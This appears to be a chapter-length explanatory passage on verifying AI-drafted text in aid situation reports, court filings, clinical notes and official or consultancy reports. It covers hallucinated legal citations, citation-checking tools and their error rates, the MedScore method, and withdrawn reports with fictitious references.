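Edwards and colleagues cite the first survey as showing that fewer than 25% of organizations have a formal policy. But the survey counted respondents, not organizations, and several respondents may work for the same large agency. This is the same kind of error as in sentence 1, where the number is about right but is applied to the wrong category.

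### Speed, misdirected aid and corrections

The argument for generated reports is that they save time, and people suffer while agencies wait for information. Nemkova and colleagues estimate that an analyst who takes up to two weeks to write a report could finish in one week by starting from a generated draft. ACAPS, whose motto is "Better approximately right than precisely wrong", would rather publish a timely analysis with caveats than none at all.

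Sentence 1 says 48,000 people are displaced, but the correct figure is 18,000. At five people to a tent, an agency that trusted the sentence would send 9,600 tents when only 3,600 were needed, perhaps while families in the next district slept outside. Waiting for a perfect count would also be a mistake, because 18,000 people need shelter tonight. The agency could load the first trucks at once, since it would need those tents under almost any plausible count, and check the figure in the bulletin before ordering the rest. The check would add only minutes to a delivery that may take days.

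A newsroom on deadline can often leave out a doubtful sentence and add it later, but an aid agency has to report the number of displaced people even when it is uncertain, because its readers need it. The agency can publish a range, or the government's figure with its date and a note that nobody else has counted.

Corrections work differently as well. A newspaper attaches a correction to the article, while a situation report usually gets a new edition that replaces the old figures. If the next edition simply gives 18,000 where the last one gave 48,000, readers may conclude that 30,000 people have gone home. The new edition should therefore state whether the situation changed or the earlier figure was wrong:

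> Displaced: 18,000 (government bulletin, 3 May). Our last report gave 48,000, which was the number of people affected. We have no reports of people returning home.

An error in a needs assessment can affect a year's work, because agencies use the assessment to plan. A correction in the next edition may come too late for an agency that has already ordered supplies such as tents, so whoever finds the error should also phone the agency's buyers.

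## Courts, clinics and official reports

Lawyers, doctors and civil servants all sign text that a chatbot may have drafted. Each field needs different sources to check the text, and mistakes harm different people in each.

| | Court filing | Clinical note | Official or consultancy report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to check it against | Court decisions and the case file | The patient's record and medical guidelines | The cited studies, the data, and the organizations described |
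| Who signs | A lawyer, or a person without one | Usually the clinician treating the patient | A minister, a department or a firm |
| What an error can lead to | A fine, a suspension or a lost case | The wrong treatment | Withdrawal, perhaps after others have relied on it |

In court, the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look for mistakes. Errors in patients' notes and consultancy reports may last longer, because few patients compare their notes with the full record and nobody has to read a consultancy's report closely. When a chatbot answers a patient directly, no one signs the answer.

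### Five checks on a cited case

American lawyers cite a court decision by its name and its place in a printed series. For example, "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter's second series. A full check of such a citation has five steps:

1. Find out whether the case exists.
2. Follow the citation and see whether it leads to that case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe a citation of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348, where the actual case is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*
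3. Find the quotation, word for word, on the cited page.
4. Read enough of the decision to see whether it supports the lawyer's point.
5. Make sure it is still good law, meaning that no later ruling has overturned it. Lawyers look this up in a citator, an index of how later courts have treated each case.

A citation can pass the first two checks and fail the rest. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court ruling, lists 16 fabricated quotations from one brief. The brief attributed 15 of them to real court decisions and one to an opponent's brief, so confirming that the cases existed would not have exposed the fabrications. The brief also claimed that an earlier court had reversed a penalty when that court had upheld it, an error that only someone who read the decision would have noticed.

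The last check matters because a real, accurately quoted case may no longer be good law. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that even the strongest models sometimes write briefs that rely on rulings later set aside.

### *Mata v. Avianca* and the 2,000 decisions since

The first well-known case of invented citations was *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline. In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel penalized two lawyers over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Elrod counts seven. One, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly came from a panel that included a real judge, and its citation led to a different case.

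Castel attached the text of "Varghese" to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial legal databases, then loaded the fake text and added links to the citations in it, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within days they replaced the text with an image. Both now put a notice above rulings that discuss invented cases. A lawyer who finds a case name in a database should open the result, because it may be a judge's warning about a fake case.

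Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It had about 712 entries in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 it had more than 2,000, and Hicks reports that over 800 of those involved licensed lawyers. Most of the others involved people representing themselves.

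The database includes only cases that a court noticed and wrote about, so it can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors. An entry also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was punished. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October and found a professional sanction recorded in only 116.

### Tools for looking up cases

The non-profit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free collection of American court records. Its Citation Lookup page shows the case that matches a citation, but if someone pastes in a whole paragraph, it looks up only the first citation. Software developers can use a separate service to check an entire brief against more than 18 million citations. Neither tool checks whether a case supports the lawyer's point. The Free Law Project is also building a free citator, but until it is ready, lawyers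 need a commercial one for the fifth check.

RealityCheck, a commercial product, first checks case names, courts and volume numbers against legal databases without using AI. A model then helps with the analysis (Above the Law, 2026). Separating these steps is sensible because a lookup gives a definite answer, while a model's assessment of whether a case supports a claim needs review.

As with scholarly references, a failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented. Liu and colleagues tested AI checkers on excerpts from legal briefs and on model-written case summaries, many with planted errors. The CourtListener lookup found nothing for 129 genuine citations. A checker built on GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24% of these, and one built on the smaller Qwen3.5-27B flagged 66%.

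The GPT-5 checker caught 82.8% of the planted errors, but only 47.6% of its flags were right. About a quarter of the citations in the full collection contained an error, so its precision would probably be lower on a careful lawyer's brief, which would have fewer errors. It caught 84.0% of misrepresented rulings and 82.6% of altered quotations. A simple text comparison should catch every altered quotation if the tool has the decision's text. The checker caught only 18.2% of wrong page numbers, largely because free databases lack the page numbers of the printed volumes.

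These excerpts were short, typically with two citations each, but the checker still ran out of its 30 permitted steps on more than a third of them. One full brief the team collected had over 1,000 citations.

In October 2026, Georgia Tech announced Mellea-LRC, a free tool that checks whether a cited case exists and whether it supports the text citing it. The tool takes about eight minutes per document, and its developers tested it on 26 court filings with falsified citations. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) calls the tool accurate but doesn't give its recall or false-alarm rate. Until those figures are available, a lawyer can use it to find suspicious citations but shouldn't rely on it to clear a filing.

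### Research tools sold to lawyers

Legal research companies offer assistants that search real cases before they answer. In a 2024 Stanford test cited by UNC Law Library, assistants from the owners of Lexis and Westlaw still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The products have changed since then, so those rates describe earlier versions.

The problem persists with tools sold to lawyers. In April 2026, a lawyer in *United States v. Farris* admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill AI, the appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Of the 117 American entries in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer and name a tool, roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. We can't tell from these counts which tools are safer, because nobody knows how many filings each one was used to write.

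General chatbots have improved, but not steadily. Liu and colleagues asked eight ChatGPT models to write legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of citations that were invented or attached to the wrong case fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with early versions of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous cases, which take longer to check.

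The strongest models now make errors that are harder to catch by looking up sources. In the tests Hicks describes, models sometimes conceded points their client could have contested, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every citation in such a brief may be correct, so finding these errors takes a lawyer who knows the case.

### Checking a clinical note against the record

A clinician who signs a generated note has to compare it with the patient's record and with what the patient said that day. In this invented example, the note has four faults:

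| Record and conversation | Generated note | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 mg of a blood-pressure drug once a day | Takes 5 mg twice a day | Contradicts the record |
| No pregnancy test on file, and nobody asked | Not pregnant | Unsupported |
| Chest pain "might be" from the new tablets | Chest pain caused by the new tablets | Overstatement |
| Allergic to penicillin | (nothing) | Omission |

The record can be wrong too. If the patient stopped taking the drug last month, a note that copies the old dose will match the record but mislead the next doctor. The clinician should ask the patient about anything that affects treatment and correct the record if necessary.

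A note that matches the record can still recommend the wrong treatment, so the clinician also has to compare its advice with current guidelines. For example, a guideline might recommend 10 mg of a drug for most adults and 5 mg for those over 75, and advise pregnant women not to take it. The claim "The recommended dose is 10 mg" would appear to be supported, but following it could harm an 80-year-old or a pregnant woman. When a checker splits the text into claims, each claim therefore has to keep its dose and any conditions, such as age or pregnancy.

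### MedScore

*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary decomposition loses these conditions. In one example, a medical answer said that a doctor might recommend a specialist if certain tests were rare or uncommon. The FActScore method turned this into "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist." The first claim states a possibility as a fact, and the second drops the condition.

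MedScore gives the model instructions and eight worked examples for splitting medical answers. The model has to keep conditions, turn advice into statements that a source can confirm, and leave out remarks such as expressions of sympathy. The researchers compared it with two older methods on 300 answers that doctors had posted on Reddit and a model had rewritten in a friendlier style. Two people also judged the claims from three of the answers:

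| Method | Claims per answer (300 answers) | Valid claims (3 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 14 of 75 |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 28 of 39 |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 |

VeriScore produced the highest share of valid claims but found only nine, and it extracted nothing from 44 of the 300 answers. Three answers are too few to give precise percentages, but the differences are large.

The score also depended heavily on what the claims were checked against. When a verifier compared MedScore's claims with the doctors' original answers, it accepted 93%. It accepted only 63% when it used passages from medical literature, often because the search found nothing relevant and the verifier still had to choose "true" or "false". OpenBioLLM, a medical model using only what it learned in training, accepted 95%, but it also accepted most of FActScore's badly formed claims, so a high score from such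 a verifier is weak evidence that the claims are true.

Huang and colleagues found that verifiers sometimes wrongly accepted claims that were too general, because many passages seemed to match them. Omitting a condition can therefore make a dangerous claim more likely to pass. The choice of sources also matters. The team removed Wikipedia from its medical sources after searches returned plots of medical films and television shows.

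MedScore is designed for general medical claims, so it treats statements about a particular patient as uncheckable. One of the rewritten answers began with "I spoke to your doctor". Medical literature can't confirm that, but a clinic's records might, and the clinic should remove the sentence if the conversation didn't happen.

Huang and colleagues also point out that the method can't measure omissions. In the invented note, leaving out the penicillin allergy would not lower the score, although it could be the most dangerous fault. To catch omissions, the clinician has to list what the note should contain, based on the record, and then look for each item. The list might include allergies, current medicines, pregnancy, abnormal results and planned follow-up. A clinician can sign the note without having done this check.

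### Official and consultancy reports

South Africa published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026. The government withdrew it on 26 April because at least 10% of its academic references were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the minister responsible said the most plausible explanation was unverified AI-generated citations. The Cabinet had approved the draft before publication, according to *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (Nozulela, 2026). The news outlet News24 later found the false references (ITWeb, 2026).

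An October 2025 report on AI agents in customer service by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, has 45 citations. GPTZero judged only five of them accurate in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Another 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had wrong titles or other invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

GPTZero sells the citation checker it used, and the tool raises many false alarms, but the company's staff also reviewed the citations by hand. They compared the 33 traceable sources with the report's claims and found that 12 fully supported them, 7 did so partly and 14 did not. Only 1 of the 5 accurate citations fully supported its claim, while 6 of the 16 that GPTZero classed as hallucinated led to a source that did. Correcting the titles would have left the unsupported claims in place.

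One claim about AI agents relied on a source whose "agents" were human employees. Sentence 1 of the sample paragraph has the same kind of error. Another claim about AI agents relied on a railway's 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed a KPMG report's claims about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. KPMG has since removed the report, as the accounting news site Going Concern notes. By then, newspapers and chatbots had repeated some of its claims.

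EY Canada, part of another Big Four firm, recalled a report on loyalty points in May 2026. One investigation found that up to 60% of the report's references were hallucinated. The report also contradicted itself, valuing unused points at $60 billion to $100 billion in the summary but at more than $200 billion on later pages (AB magazine, 2026).

Routine checks could have caught all of these errors:

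| Report | Error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft policy | References to works that don't exist | Search for every title before the Cabinet sees the draft |
| KPMG | A 2019 press release cited for AI agents | Open the source and look for the claim |
| KPMG | Disputed claims about four organizations | Send each organization the paragraph about it |
| EY Canada | Two values for the same thing | Compare every figure in the summary with the main text |

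The EY check needs no outside source, and software can do most of it. Asking an organization to confirm a description takes longer, and the organization may object to criticism that is true. But the KPMG case studies were mostly about which products a company used, and the company would know that.

### Fines, disclosure and signatures

Fines alone give lawyers little reason to check citations. If a brief has 30 citations, each takes ten minutes to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, a full check costs $1,500. The median sum in American decisions that ordered a lawyer to pay was $3,000, by Vaquill AI's count, which includes awards of legal fees. If that were the only risk, checking would save money only if the chance of a penalty was above 50%.

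The largest sum in the count was over $110,000, but other consequences matter more. In June 2026, an appeals court fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. A client can also lose a case. Even so, the number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. This rise doesn't prove that penalties have no effect, because more lawyers were using AI and courts were watching for mistakes.

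Courts also consider what lawyers do after someone finds an error. The court in *Fletcher* ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. This approach encourages lawyers to correct errors promptly, but it doesn't make them check before filing.

Some courts have tried requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure may help a judge decide which filings need a closer look, but it is less useful as AI use becomes normal. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work. A disclosure also doesn't show whether anyone checked the citations. The court in *Fletcher* had considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text. It dropped the idea because the rules already required accurate filings.

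Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), which took effect in June, anyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers, vouches that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The order replaces local requirements to disclose AI use. It seems better than disclosure, because a false citation misleads the court whether a chatbot or a clerk produced it.

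A promise to check citations is harder to keep without access to the sources. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill AI counted, and few of them can afford Westlaw or Lexis. In Canada, a free database covers judgments from all the country's courts, and Liu and colleagues cite a tribunal that expected a litigant to do "a simple search" there. Better free access to judgments might prevent more errors among these litigants than larger fines would.

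Official reports rarely have an opposing lawyer or a judge to enforce accuracy. South Africa's Cabinet approved an AI policy that Minister Malatsi later withdrew over fake references. The minister then promised "consequence management", according to Bulletin's *Minister Malatsi withdraws AI policy over fake references scandal*. Approval is more useful if the approver can see what someone has checked.

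If a health ministry were publishing the sample paragraph, its approval form could list each claim with the exact words of its source and the name of whoever opened the source. The space beside Marten and Osei's study would be blank, so even a minister who knew nothing about cholera could refuse to sign.
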